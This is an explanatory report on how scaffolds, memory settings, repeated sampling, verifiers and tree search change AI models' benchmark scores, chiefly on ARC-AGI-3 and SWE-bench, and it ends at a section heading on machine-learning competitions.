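Fine-tuning a model for a scaffold can lower its score without one. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) includes a test in which models write a missing method in Django. An untuned Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 52.92 without a scaffold and 0 in SWE-agent with a limit of ten steps. SWE-agent-LM-7B, which was fine-tuned for SWE-agent, scored 24.51 in the scaffold and 5.85 without it. At 32 billion parameters, the tuned model scored higher than the untuned one both in SWE-agent (39.62 against 8.59) and without a scaffold (66.57 against 64.07).

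## ARC-AGI-3: what the model is allowed to remember

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player often can't go back and look at something again, whereas a coding agent can usually recover lost history by reopening a file or rerunning the tests. The ARC-AGI-3 score therefore depends heavily on what the scaffold lets the model keep. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one scaffold and 99.9% in another, although neither contained any advice on how to play.

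### The games and the score

ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, makes the benchmark and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes between moves. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning, then apply that knowledge to later levels, which combine the rules in harder ways. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered only games that at least two of them finished.

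ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. The 25 public ones have 183 levels in total, according to *Schema* (2026). ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games and reserves the other 55 for its competition.

The score compares the number of actions the agent took with the number people needed. If the human baseline for level $l$ is $h_l$ actions and the agent took $a_l$, the level score is

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

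The baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. An agent that needs twice as many actions scores 25% for the level. ARC Prize stops an agent that reaches five times the baseline, where the level score would be 4%. Thinking, retries and tool calls don't count as actions.

A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a six-level game, an agent that plays the first three levels at the human pace and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or 28.6%. Forgetting therefore lowers a model's score by wasting actions, and may also stop the model from reaching the later levels, which count most.

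### Memory in the official scaffold of July 2026

ARC Prize wanted to measure models without help from scaffold designers, so its official scaffold was minimal and gave the model no tools. In a short prompt, ARC Prize asked the model to win the game and reply with an action, and told it that its entire reply would carry over to the next turn.

Many current models first write reasoning that the developer's software hides, then a visible reply. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the scaffold kept the visible replies but discarded the hidden reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning that had led to them. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages.

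Under that limit, the history could hold at most about 42 grids, since a grid of 64 by 64 cells takes at least 4,096 characters. One public game has a level that takes people about 50 actions. If an agent needed as many actions as people do, its first moves would drop out of the history before it finished the level.

Under these conditions, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the semi-private games and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, based on 160 replays, attributed the failures to weak reasoning. The models noticed what an action did but failed to turn it into a general rule, mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris, or completed a level without understanding why.

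Forgetting could produce some of the same symptoms. GPT-5.5 named the right idea in one game and then kept trying others, as a model might if it had to interpret the game anew at every turn. But forgetting explains Opus 4.7's errors less well. That model tended to settle on a wrong theory and keep acting on it, so it was apparently carrying its conclusions forward.

### OpenAI's test of two settings

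On 29 July 2026, OpenAI published a test of GPT-5.6 Sol with two changes to the scaffold. Retained reasoning kept the model's private reasoning in the conversation from one action to the next, and compaction summarised old material instead of deleting it. Both are general settings in OpenAI's newer API, and OpenAI uses them in ChatGPT and Codex.

On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. With its reasoning retained, the model spent less time thinking before each action because it no longer had to work out the game from scratch. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first.

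OpenAI ran this test itself and had an interest in a higher score. The result shows only the combined effect of the two settings. OpenAI's change in window size, from 175,000 characters to 175,000 tokens, was probably unimportant because the text is mostly grids, in which one character is about one token.

GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8% comes from the semi-private games, so the difference between it and the published 38.3% reflects a change of games as well as a change of scaffold. The comparison in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* has the same problem, because Claude Opus 5's 30.2% also comes from the semi-private games. OpenAI's settings multiplied Sol's score on the public games by 2.9. If they had the same effect on the semi-private games, Sol would score about 22%, still below Opus 5.

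It isn't clear whether the public or the semi-private games are harder in general. The technical report calls the public games easier, but ARC Prize says in its current testing policy that they are harder and that it expects higher scores on the semi-private games. Sol, at least, did better on the public games in the official scaffold.

### GPT-6 Astra in two official scaffolds

ARC Prize has since adopted a second scaffold of its own. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, compares it with the original. The Standard scaffold gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter preserves private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, as OpenAI's test had done. The table gives the scores and total costs on the semi-private games:

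| Reasoning effort | Standard | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

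The usual headline, 62.7% against 99.9%, compares the best run in each scaffold, and those runs used different reasoning settings. At equal settings, the gap ranges from 35.9 to 80.5 points. ARC Prize runs each configuration once by policy, so differences of a point or two within the Provider Adapter column mean little, but the gaps between the columns are far too large to be run-to-run variation.

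Reasoning effort changes the Standard score by up to 45.2 points and the Provider Adapter score by only 3.2. The most likely reason is that in the Standard scaffold the model has to reconstruct its understanding from grids and notes every turn. At high effort, it can think long enough to do this and to write good notes for the next turn. ARC Prize found that Astra's notes were unusually precise, with compact shorthand for object positions, controls and the order of planned moves. In the Provider Adapter, the model can reuse what it has already worked out, so it needs to think less each turn. Its scores there are also near 100%, which leaves little room for effort to make a difference.

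In the Standard scaffold, Astra scored 35.2% with no private reasoning but only 17.5% at low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but the cause may be what the scaffold keeps. Without private reasoning, the model has to do any thinking in its visible reply, which the scaffold preserves. At low effort, it may move that thinking into its private reasoning, which the scaffold discards, without thinking enough to make up for the loss. Reading the replies from both runs could test this explanation.

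The Provider Adapter cost 34% to 60% less at every effort level. Across both sets of games, its runs were about 3.7 times as fast, and it used 49% fewer tokens in the 167 cases where both scaffolds solved the same game at the same effort. Its runs also got cheaper as effort increased, probably because the model played more efficiently. Each action it avoids saves a call in which it rereads its history. At max effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

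### Whether the Standard scaffold had changed

Astra scored 62.7%, about eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Both are official scores in the provider-neutral scaffold, but they are comparable only if that scaffold was the same in July and September.

OpenAI wrote in July that old messages disappear when the history grows too long, while ARC Prize wrote in September that the model can carry its chosen notes through the whole game. Both can be true, because a model can copy its important notes into each new reply before the old replies disappear. The technical report's prompt from April had already told models that their replies would carry over. ARC Prize announced no change in its September post, so the scaffold was probably the same in the respects that matter here. The code is public, as ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* documents, so anyone could compare its versions to check.

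Press coverage often made a worse comparison. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% in the Provider Adapter with Sol's 7.8% in the Standard scaffold. But the headline overstates the harness's role. GPT-5.6 Sol still scored only 38.3% on the public games when OpenAI tested it with the same two features, so a large part of Astra's result must come from the model.

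### A common interface or production settings

ARC Prize argues that the Standard scaffold makes models comparable by giving them a shared interface. If each company brings its own software, a higher score may reflect better software or more work on the benchmark. ARC Prize also thinks a future system with human-level general intelligence should be able to decide for itself what to write down.

OpenAI argues for testing models as its customers use them. It trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so a scaffold that removes that reasoning tests them under a condition that ChatGPT and Codex users don't face. A common interface may also disadvantage some developers. According to The Decoder, the dispute was partly about whether ARC Prize had called OpenAI's models through an older kind of API that lacked features Anthropic's API already offered.

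François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted much of OpenAI's case. He ruled out scaffolds that contain knowledge of the benchmark but allowed general API settings open to every user. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings but considered it tolerable if they clearly report their settings and costs. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result.

Retained reasoning and compaction add no information about the games, so any gain they produce reflects what the model could already do under the conditions its maker intended. The Provider Adapter score is therefore the better guide to what developers using Astra will get. It is less suited to ranking models from different companies, because it also depends on how well each company's compaction works. The Standard scaffold avoids that problem but rewards skill at writing notes that can be used without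 the original reasoning.

### Claude Opus 5 and the 99.95% claim

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the model's official score as 30.16%, measured on 24 July at high reasoning effort. Amazon's Strands team later reported 99.95% for the same model in its open-source agent software. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* presents the difference as what a model loses without a scaffold.

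The two scores come from different games. Strands' 99.95% comes from 25 games, which is the size of the public set, while the 30.16% comes from the 55 semi-private games, which only ARC Prize can run. Strands also reported its score itself, although it has published the code.

The public games offer a fairer baseline. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that when Opus 5 came out, models, including Opus 5, had completed only six of the 25 games in the official scaffold. Opus 5 was the first to complete five of those, so it had finished five or six games. In Strands it finished all 25. If the report is accurate, the scaffold has a very large effect even on the same games.

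That effect includes much more than memory. The Strands software saves the current grid in one file and appends every grid to a log. The model can search the log with ordinary command-line tools, and write and run its own programs. The model then saves a list of moves, which the software carries out before calling it again. Each call starts a fresh agent, so the files are the model's long-term memory. Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games. In the official test it had no file storage and no way to run code.

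Strands built on code from *PRO-LONG* (2026), a research scaffold that keeps a complete log and lets the model retrieve parts of it. On the public games, with a limit of 500 actions, *PRO-LONG* reports results close to those of the strongest earlier scaffolds while using a sixth to a quarter as many tokens. ARC Prize also ran Astra in this scaffold. For a maze game, the model wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the movements of patrols. ARC Prize warns that such results combine the abilities of the model and its tools, and that its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

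It is hard to judge how far Strands adapted its software to the public games. Searching files and running programs are general abilities, and a log of past grids would suit any game in this format. But the underlying scaffold had already been tested on the same 25 games. ARC Prize keeps public scores off its official leaderboard for this reason, and it released a program that gets 100% on the public set by replaying human moves.

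In an early experiment by ARC Prize, such scaffolds transferred unevenly. ARC Prize hired researchers to build general scaffolds using three public games, then tested the scaffolds on the rest. A scaffold from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game, but on another the model scored 0% with or without it. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that gains on familiar games don't carry over to unfamiliar ones. But the scaffold's designers had used neither of these games, so it did help greatly on one game that was new to it. Only a run on the semi-private games would show how much of the Strands result carries over.

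### Smaller changes once memory is in place

Work published since September has tested scaffolds that already give the model files and a lasting conversation. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) changed a single instruction in an agent based on Codex. The new instruction encouraged the model to stop and report when it ran into difficulty. A simple program then resumed the same conversation with a reminder of the goal but no advice about the game.

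This raised ARC-AGI-3 scores by 1.37 to 7.29 points across GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at two effort levels each. It also used more tokens, so some of the gain may come from extra thinking. An agent Rodionov designed specifically for ARC-AGI-3 still did better, partly because of how it handled lost games. The general agent already had the convention for restarting a game, but having the program restart games instead recovered about 34% to 60% of the gap between the two agents.

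More experience didn't always help. In a set of maze tasks, Rodionov gave the agent seven tutorial mazes before the scored one. The tutorials lowered GPT-5.5's scores at both effort levels, though they helped GPT-5.6 Sol at xhigh effort.

### Tight and wide windows in coding

The closest coding counterpart is Lewis's comparison of two configurations, both running Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model. The plain one kept the whole conversation and stopped when the context window was full. The other shortened old tool results and interrupted repetition.

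Lewis repeated the comparison with larger windows and on tasks from SWE-Bench Pro:

| Tasks | Window in tokens | Plain | With shortening and interruptions | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 169 from Verified | 20,480 | 43 | 72 | < 0.0001 |
| 169 from Verified | 43,008 | 76 | 87 | 0.06 |
| 169 from Verified | 262,144 | 102 | 101 | 1 |
| 316 from Pro | 49,152 | 31 | 72 | < 0.0001 |
| 316 from Pro | 262,144 | 101 | 99 | 0.84 |

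Almost no run filled a window of 262,144 tokens, and at that size context management no longer gave an advantage. Widening the window to that size from 20,480 tokens gave the plain configuration 59 more Verified solutions, while managing context in the smaller window gave 29 more. This comparison is approximate because Lewis ran the window sizes at different times. Fan and colleagues also found that context management helped less as windows grew.

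The managed runs did better in the tight window, but they took about twice as many turns and read 80.7 million prompt tokens, compared with 37.8 million for the plain runs, mainly because the plain runs stopped when they ran out of room. The experiment tested shortening, interruptions and a few safeguards for commands together, so the results don't show how much each contributed to the gain. The package also helped other models without retuning. In the smallest window, Devstral went from 22 solved tasks to 53, Qwen3.8 from 32 to 54 and Nemotron from 16 to 25, though Nemotron's increase was not significant.

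A third benchmark, FeatureBench, is a partial exception to the pattern. With the wide window, the average share of required tests that passed still rose from 23.9% to 30.7%, but the number of complete solutions stayed at 5 out of 183. The two results came from different versions of the software, which weakens the comparison.

*When the harness decides success* (2026) distinguishes lost information that an agent can look up again from information that it can't, which helps explain why memory matters much more in some tasks than in others. In a repository, the files still contain the agent's edits, and a test will usually produce the same result when run again. The paper also cites an experiment by Mehta and Datta on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, in which simply deleting old history cut success from 56.7% to 22.0%. Preserving the agent's plan didn't close the gap.

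A model also can't look up its private reasoning again after a scaffold discards it. The July scaffold for ARC-AGI-3 discarded that reasoning after every action, no matter how much room was left in the context window, so a larger window alone would not have fixed the problem.

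## Repeated sampling and choosing among attempts

A scaffold can run the model several times on the same task and submit one of the results. The model's output is partly random, so a later attempt may succeed where the first one failed. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran an open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, up to 250 times on each SWE-bench Lite task. They used Moatless Tools, an open-source scaffold for searching and editing code, and each attempt was a complete run from scratch. The model solved 15.9% of the tasks with a single attempt and 56% at least once in 250 attempts.

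### How coverage grows

To estimate pass@k, an evaluator makes $n$ attempts at a task, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, and counts the $c$ correct ones. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain at least one correct attempt:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) explains why the obvious formula, $1-(1-c/n)^k$, underestimates pass@k on average. Suppose a model solves a task half the time, so its true pass@2 is 0.75, and the evaluator samples only two attempts. Both fail a quarter of the time, one succeeds half the time, and both succeed a quarter of the time. The obvious formula gives 0, 0.75 and 1 respectively, which averages 0.625. The unbiased formula gives 0, 1 and 1, which averages 0.75. The difference is small when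 there are many attempts. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), 50 of 200 attempts are correct, and pass@10 is 0.948 by the unbiased formula and 0.944 by the obvious one.

Coverage rises quickly at first and then slowly, because tasks differ in difficulty. The table gives the chance that at least one attempt succeeds on three imaginary tasks:

| Success rate of one attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 25 attempts | 250 attempts |
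|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 72% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 2% | 12% | 71% |
| Average of the three | 19% | 41% | 61% | 90% |

The first few attempts solve the easy tasks, and later attempts mostly help with the hard ones. The DeepSeek model shows the same pattern. At least one of five attempts succeeded on 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite tasks, compared with the 58% expected if every attempt had a 15.9% chance on every task. Even 250 attempts raised this to only 56%. Each doubling of the number of attempts added about 6 percentage points up to five attempts and a little under 5 after that.

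Brown and colleagues found that, for most of the models and tasks they tested, coverage $c$ after $k$ attempts follows the curve $c \approx \exp(ak^b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. But sampling can't help if the model never produces a correct answer. On a set of competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B's coverage rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000, while every Pythia model stayed at zero.

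### Why coverage is not a score

Brown and colleagues compare the 56% with 43%, the best single-attempt result on SWE-bench Lite at the time, which came from a system that combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The comparison gives the DeepSeek model an advantage, because the 56% relies on the benchmark's hidden tests to find the correct attempt. A developer with a new bug report doesn't have those tests. A scaffold that picked one of the 250 attempts at random would solve 15.9% of the tasks on average, so any gain over that depends on how well the scaffold chooses.

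Sampling also gives grading errors more chances to count as successes. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite tasks have flaky tests, which can pass and fail the same patch on different runs. Their results were similar without these tasks. Tests can also pass a poor patch every time. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the research organisation METR recruited four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review agents' patches, and found that many patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. A task with such weak tests counts as covered once any attempt passes them, which becomes more likely as $k$ grows.

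### Ways of choosing an attempt

Suppose a scaffold has five candidate patches for the Django login bug. It can have a model write a test from the bug report, perhaps one that logs in without a username and checks that Django makes no database query, and then discard any patch that fails. This method is only as reliable as the test. The maintainers' fix also covers a missing password, so a test that omits only the username would accept a patch that doesn't handle a missing password. A mistaken test can also reject a correct patch.

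The project's existing tests can show whether a patch breaks something that used to work. ByteDance describes an agent that picks the existing tests relevant to the issue, checks that they pass on the original code, and eliminates any candidate patch that fails them. It doesn't use the benchmark's hidden tests. A patch that does nothing would also pass the existing tests, so this method can't show that a patch fixes the bug.

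Another method is majority voting, which works best when answers are easy to compare, as in mathematics. Two correct patches may look different, so the scaffold first needs a way to identify equivalent candidates. Voting also fails when correct answers are rare. On a set of mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues increased the number of attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 100 to 10,000. Coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best result from voting or from a reward model, which scores each answer, rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

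A scaffold can also choose among attempts using a trained verifier, typically one trained on earlier attempts with known outcomes. *R2E-Gym* (2025) found that trained verifiers complement those that run tests. A test can expose a definite failure but can't rank the patches that pass it, whereas a trained verifier can rank them without running code. Combining the two reached 51% on SWE-bench Verified, a record for open-weight models at the time.

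Finally, a general-purpose model can act as the judge. Augment Code's *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* describes an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet that uses OpenAI's o1 to combine the results of several attempts. In other systems, the model judges its own attempts. This requires no second model, but the model may repeat the misunderstanding that produced a bad patch.

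### The effect of an imperfect verifier

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3, and that a verifier accepts 90% of correct attempts and 20% of wrong ones. The scaffold submits the first attempt that the verifier accepts, or nothing if the verifier rejects them all. An attempt is both correct and accepted with probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and both wrong and accepted with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The chance that an accepted attempt is correct is therefore

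$$\frac{0.27}{0.27+0.14} \approx 0.66$$

This figure doesn't depend on the number of attempts. More attempts only make it more likely that the verifier accepts something:

| Attempts allowed | Coverage | Tasks the system solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% |
| 3 | 66% | 52% |
| 5 | 83% | 61% |
| 10 | 97% | 66% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 66% |

With five attempts, the verifier accepts at least one on 93% of tasks, and 66% of those submissions are correct, so the system solves about 61% of tasks. Allowing ten attempts adds less than 5 points. A verifier that accepted only 10% of wrong attempts would raise the result to about 69% with five attempts, which is more than unlimited sampling would achieve with the original verifier.

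Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show that this ceiling applies to any verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers. They tested it on two collections of short programming exercises, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Each exercise's ordinary tests served as the verifier, and a much larger set of tests checked whether the accepted code was correct. In one exercise, a function had to return only the positive numbers from a list. One model's code also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the ordinary tests contained only whole numbers.

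Weaker models produced more of these false positives. For some, code that passed the ordinary tests was wrong so often that no number of attempts could match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy.

The worked example treats all tasks as equally hard. On a real benchmark, the accuracy of accepted attempts falls as sampling continues, because the tasks still unsolved after several attempts tend to be hard. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a model based on Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval+. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The verifier accepts every correct attempt and a quarter of the wrong ones.

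An accepted attempt is then correct 96% of the time on an easy task but only 37% of the time on a hard one. If the verifier rejects the first attempt, the chance that the task is easy drops from 58% to 17%, and a second rejection lowers it to 3%. A third attempt has a 15% chance of producing a correct answer that the verifier accepts and a 21% chance of producing a wrong one that it accepts. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should stop after two attempts.

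In the HumanEval+ experiments, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models examined when the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the reward for a correct one. These numbers may not carry over to coding agents, because the exercises are much smaller than repository bugs, the models date from 2024 or earlier, and people wrote the tests that served as the verifier. Tests written by a model could also reject correct code. The argument about the ceiling doesn't depend on these details.

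### Claude with one attempt and with several

Anthropic has published two kinds of score for several of its models, one from a single attempt and one from a larger budget of parallel attempts, from which a scoring system picks the best. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, Brand and Denain list 62.3% and 70.2%, while Anthropic's *The best AI for developers* gives the higher score as 70.3%.

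The difference of about 8 points is slightly too large, because the two scores seem to count tasks differently. Awesome Papernotes' *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet*, a secondary source, gives the single-attempt score as 63.7% on the 489 tasks that Anthropic ran. That is about 311 tasks, or 62.3% of the full 500, so the lower of the two scores probably counts the 11 tasks that Anthropic didn't run as failures. On the same 489 tasks, the gain is 6.6 points, or about 32 tasks. The higher score is also the top of the 17.4-point spread listed earlier for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in different scaffolds, and the spread is 10.9 points without it.

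The table adds later models, with scores from Beebom's *Anthropic’s Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 Set a New Benchmark* and Verdent's *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026):

| Model | One attempt | Best of parallel attempts | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.7% | 70.3% | 6.6 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 79.4% | 6.9 | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 80.2% | 7.5 | 27% |
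| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 82.0% | 4.8 | 21% |

Parallel attempts removed roughly a fifth to a quarter of the failures each time, but their cost is unclear. Anthropic's note on the method for the Claude 4 models, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code*, mentions "an internal scoring model" but doesn't give the number of attempts. Interconnects calls the presentation arguably misleading because users can't get the version that produced the higher scores. Users could run several attempts themselves, but they would need their own way of choosing among them. Augment Code tried majority voting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but didn't take it further because it judged the extra cost unrealistic for everyday use.

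Verdent, which sells a coding agent, also reports coverage for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its own scaffold. On the 500 Verified tasks, pass@1 was 76.1% and pass@3 was 81.2%. If the model had a 76.1% chance of solving each task on every attempt, three attempts would cover 98.6%. The reported figure is much lower, so the model mostly fails the same tasks each time. Choosing among three attempts with a perfect verifier would therefore raise the score by only 5.1 points.

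NVIDIA's results for Nemotron 3.5 Super also show small gains. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the model made three attempts at each task and judged them itself. This added 1.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, 2.4 on SWE-Bench Pro and 1.9 on SWE-bench Multilingual. The gain on Verified is only five or six tasks, which could be due to chance.

### Three verifiers on the same attempts

*SWE-World* (2026) compares three trained verifiers on the same set of attempts, so the scores differ only because the verifiers choose different attempts. The model SWT-32B made up to eight attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified. It resolved 55.0% of the tasks with one attempt.

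| Verifier | Score when choosing from 8 attempts | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym's, 14 billion parameters | 59.4% | 4.4 |
| OpenHands', 32 billion parameters | 59.6% | 4.6 |
| SWE-World's SWR-32B | 68.2% | 13.2 |

SWR-32B predicts the report a test run would produce, without running any tests, and bases its judgement on that prediction. The other two verifiers give a score without this step. *SWE-World* attributes SWR-32B's advantage to its closer analysis of what the code would do, which helps it separate correct patches from nearly correct ones. SWR-32B's results kept improving up to eight attempts, while those of the other verifiers levelled off early.

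The comparison doesn't prove that predicting a test report is the better method in general. SWR-32B is more than twice the size of the R2E-Gym verifier. The same project also built SWR-32B and the model that made the attempts, so SWR-32B may suit that model's patches particularly well.

A trained verifier also complicates a fixed-model comparison. The 13.2 points count as an effect of the scaffold because the weights of the model that writes the patches stay the same, but the scaffold now contains a second model of about the same size, trained to judge patches. Part of the gain comes from that training, unlike a gain from a better prompt or a tool that shortens old output.

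### Retrying within one attempt

An agent that sees an error message and tries again is still making one attempt. *SWE-Master* (2026) calls giving an agent more turns within an attempt sequential scaling, and running several attempts and choosing one parallel scaling. It tested sequential scaling by raising the turn limit from 25 to 150 while holding the context window at 128,000 tokens. Its best model resolved 61.4% of SWE-bench Verified. This score is still pass@1, because the agent submits only one patch and needs no verifier to choose it.

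A retry after an error can use information about what went wrong, but it also keeps the assumptions that led to the error. GPT-4 Turbo's edits in SWE-agent were much less likely to succeed after one failure, although this may also be because the harder edits were the ones that failed. An independent attempt discards the earlier mistake along with any useful information the agent had found, and it may repeat the mistake anyway.

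The two approaches also differ in cost. Without compaction, the total text a model reads grows with the square of the number of turns, so one run of 150 turns reads nearly six times as much as six runs of 25, though caching makes the rereading cheaper. But each short run has to find the relevant code again, and a task that needs 40 turns will fail in all six.

Some methods fall between the two. *SWE-Replay* (2026) reuses parts of earlier attempts instead of starting each new attempt from the beginning. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) searches within an attempt by dropping weak steps during the run.

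### Results at equal cost

Several attempts with a cheap model can cost less than one attempt with an expensive model. Brown and colleagues compared three models on SWE-bench Lite in the same scaffold at 2024 prices:

| Model | Attempts per task | Tasks solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

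The DeepSeek figure is again coverage, while the other two are scores a user could get. To match Claude's 26.7% with five attempts, a verifier would have to capture 79% of the gain from 15.9% to 29.6%. At Claude's price, however, the DeepSeek model could make about 23 attempts. If coverage rose by the same amount with each doubling between 5 and 250 attempts, it would be about 40% at 23 attempts, and the verifier would need to capture only 45% of the possible gain. The verifier's own cost would reduce this advantage, and the larger number of wrong patches would make choosing a correct one harder.

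Whether a smaller model is the better choice for sampling depends on the task. Brown and colleagues also compared Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters using the same amount of computation. The small model always had higher coverage on the three sets of mathematics problems for which they report this comparison, but the large one almost always did better on competitive programming.

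*SWE-Replay* compares its method with ordinary repeated sampling using the same model. On SWE-bench Verified, it reports better scores at up to 17.4% lower cost. With Devstral-Small-2 in mini-SWE-agent, it reports performance gains of up to 22.6% and savings of up to 9.0% on SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual.

A scaffold can also save money by stopping once its verifier accepts an attempt. In the worked example, this takes 2.3 attempts on average instead of five and solves the same share of tasks. Stopping early isn't possible with a verifier that ranks attempts against one another, because the ranking requires all of them.

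## Planning and tree search around a model

Repeated sampling starts every attempt from scratch. Other scaffolds organise the model's calls so that later work builds on earlier work.

### From a loop to a tree

The simplest structure is the basic agent loop. In 2022, Shunyu Yao and colleagues named a version of it ReAct (short for reasoning and acting). In this version, the model also writes down its reasoning between actions. On the Django login bug, the model might note that the extra query probably comes from the user lookup, open that file, and revise the idea after reading the code. A ReAct agent follows a single path, so if it goes wrong, it has to undo its edits and continue with the failed work still in its history.

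A plan-then-act scaffold has the model write a plan and then work through it. Tests by Fan and colleagues showed that this mainly helps models that would otherwise stop early.

In Reflexion, a 2023 method by Noah Shinn and colleagues, the model writes a short account of what went wrong after a failed attempt, and the scaffold includes it in the prompt for the next attempt. The method depends on a reliable way to tell whether an attempt failed. If a model-written test rejects a correct patch, the model will try to explain a mistake it didn't make.

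Tree search keeps many partial solutions and can return to any of them. Each one has a value estimate, a number for how promising it looks. A greedy search always extends the partial solution with the highest estimate, while other methods also explore branches they have hardly tried.

### One cycle of Monte Carlo tree search

Suppose a scaffold has made five tries at the Django bug. Four built on idea A, an early return in the login function, and their values averaged 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other built on idea B, a change to the function that looks up users, and its value was 0.4.

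The cycle starts with selection. The rule for choosing a branch is the "tree policy" in the terms of *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021), a review of the method. A common rule gives branch $i$ the score

$$\bar{v}_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i}}$$

where $\bar{v}_i$ is the branch's average value, $n_i$ is the number of tries on it, $N$ is the total number of tries, and $c$ sets how strongly the search favours neglected branches. With $c = 0.5$, A scores 0.92 and B scores 1.03. The scaffold picks B despite its lower average, because one try says little about it.

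The scaffold then expands the tree by loading the files as they stood at B and having the model make another change. It evaluates the result by running tests or asking a model to judge it. A board game program can instead play quick moves to the end and see who wins, but a repository has no equivalent. In this example, the change breaks some existing tests and gets a value of 0.2.

Finally, the scaffold updates every node on the path back to the root. B's average over two tries falls to 0.3 and its score falls to 0.77, while A's score rises to 0.93. The scaffold therefore selects A in the next cycle.

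When the search returns from node B to node A, the working directory still contains B's edits. If the scaffold saved a Git commit at every node, it can check out A's commit. Git doesn't restore installed packages, a changed database or files outside the repository, so a snapshot of the whole container is safer. The scaffold must also restore the conversation, or the model will refer to edits that no longer exist.

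Tree search needs to return to earlier states, which some environments don't allow. In 2024, Koh and colleagues applied it to web tasks and SWE-Search applied it to SWE-bench Lite. Actions on the web are much harder to reverse than code edits, since an agent can't take back an order it has placed or a message it has sent. In ARC-AGI-3, exploring a branch in the real game uses up actions and lowers the score.

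### Machine-learning competitions

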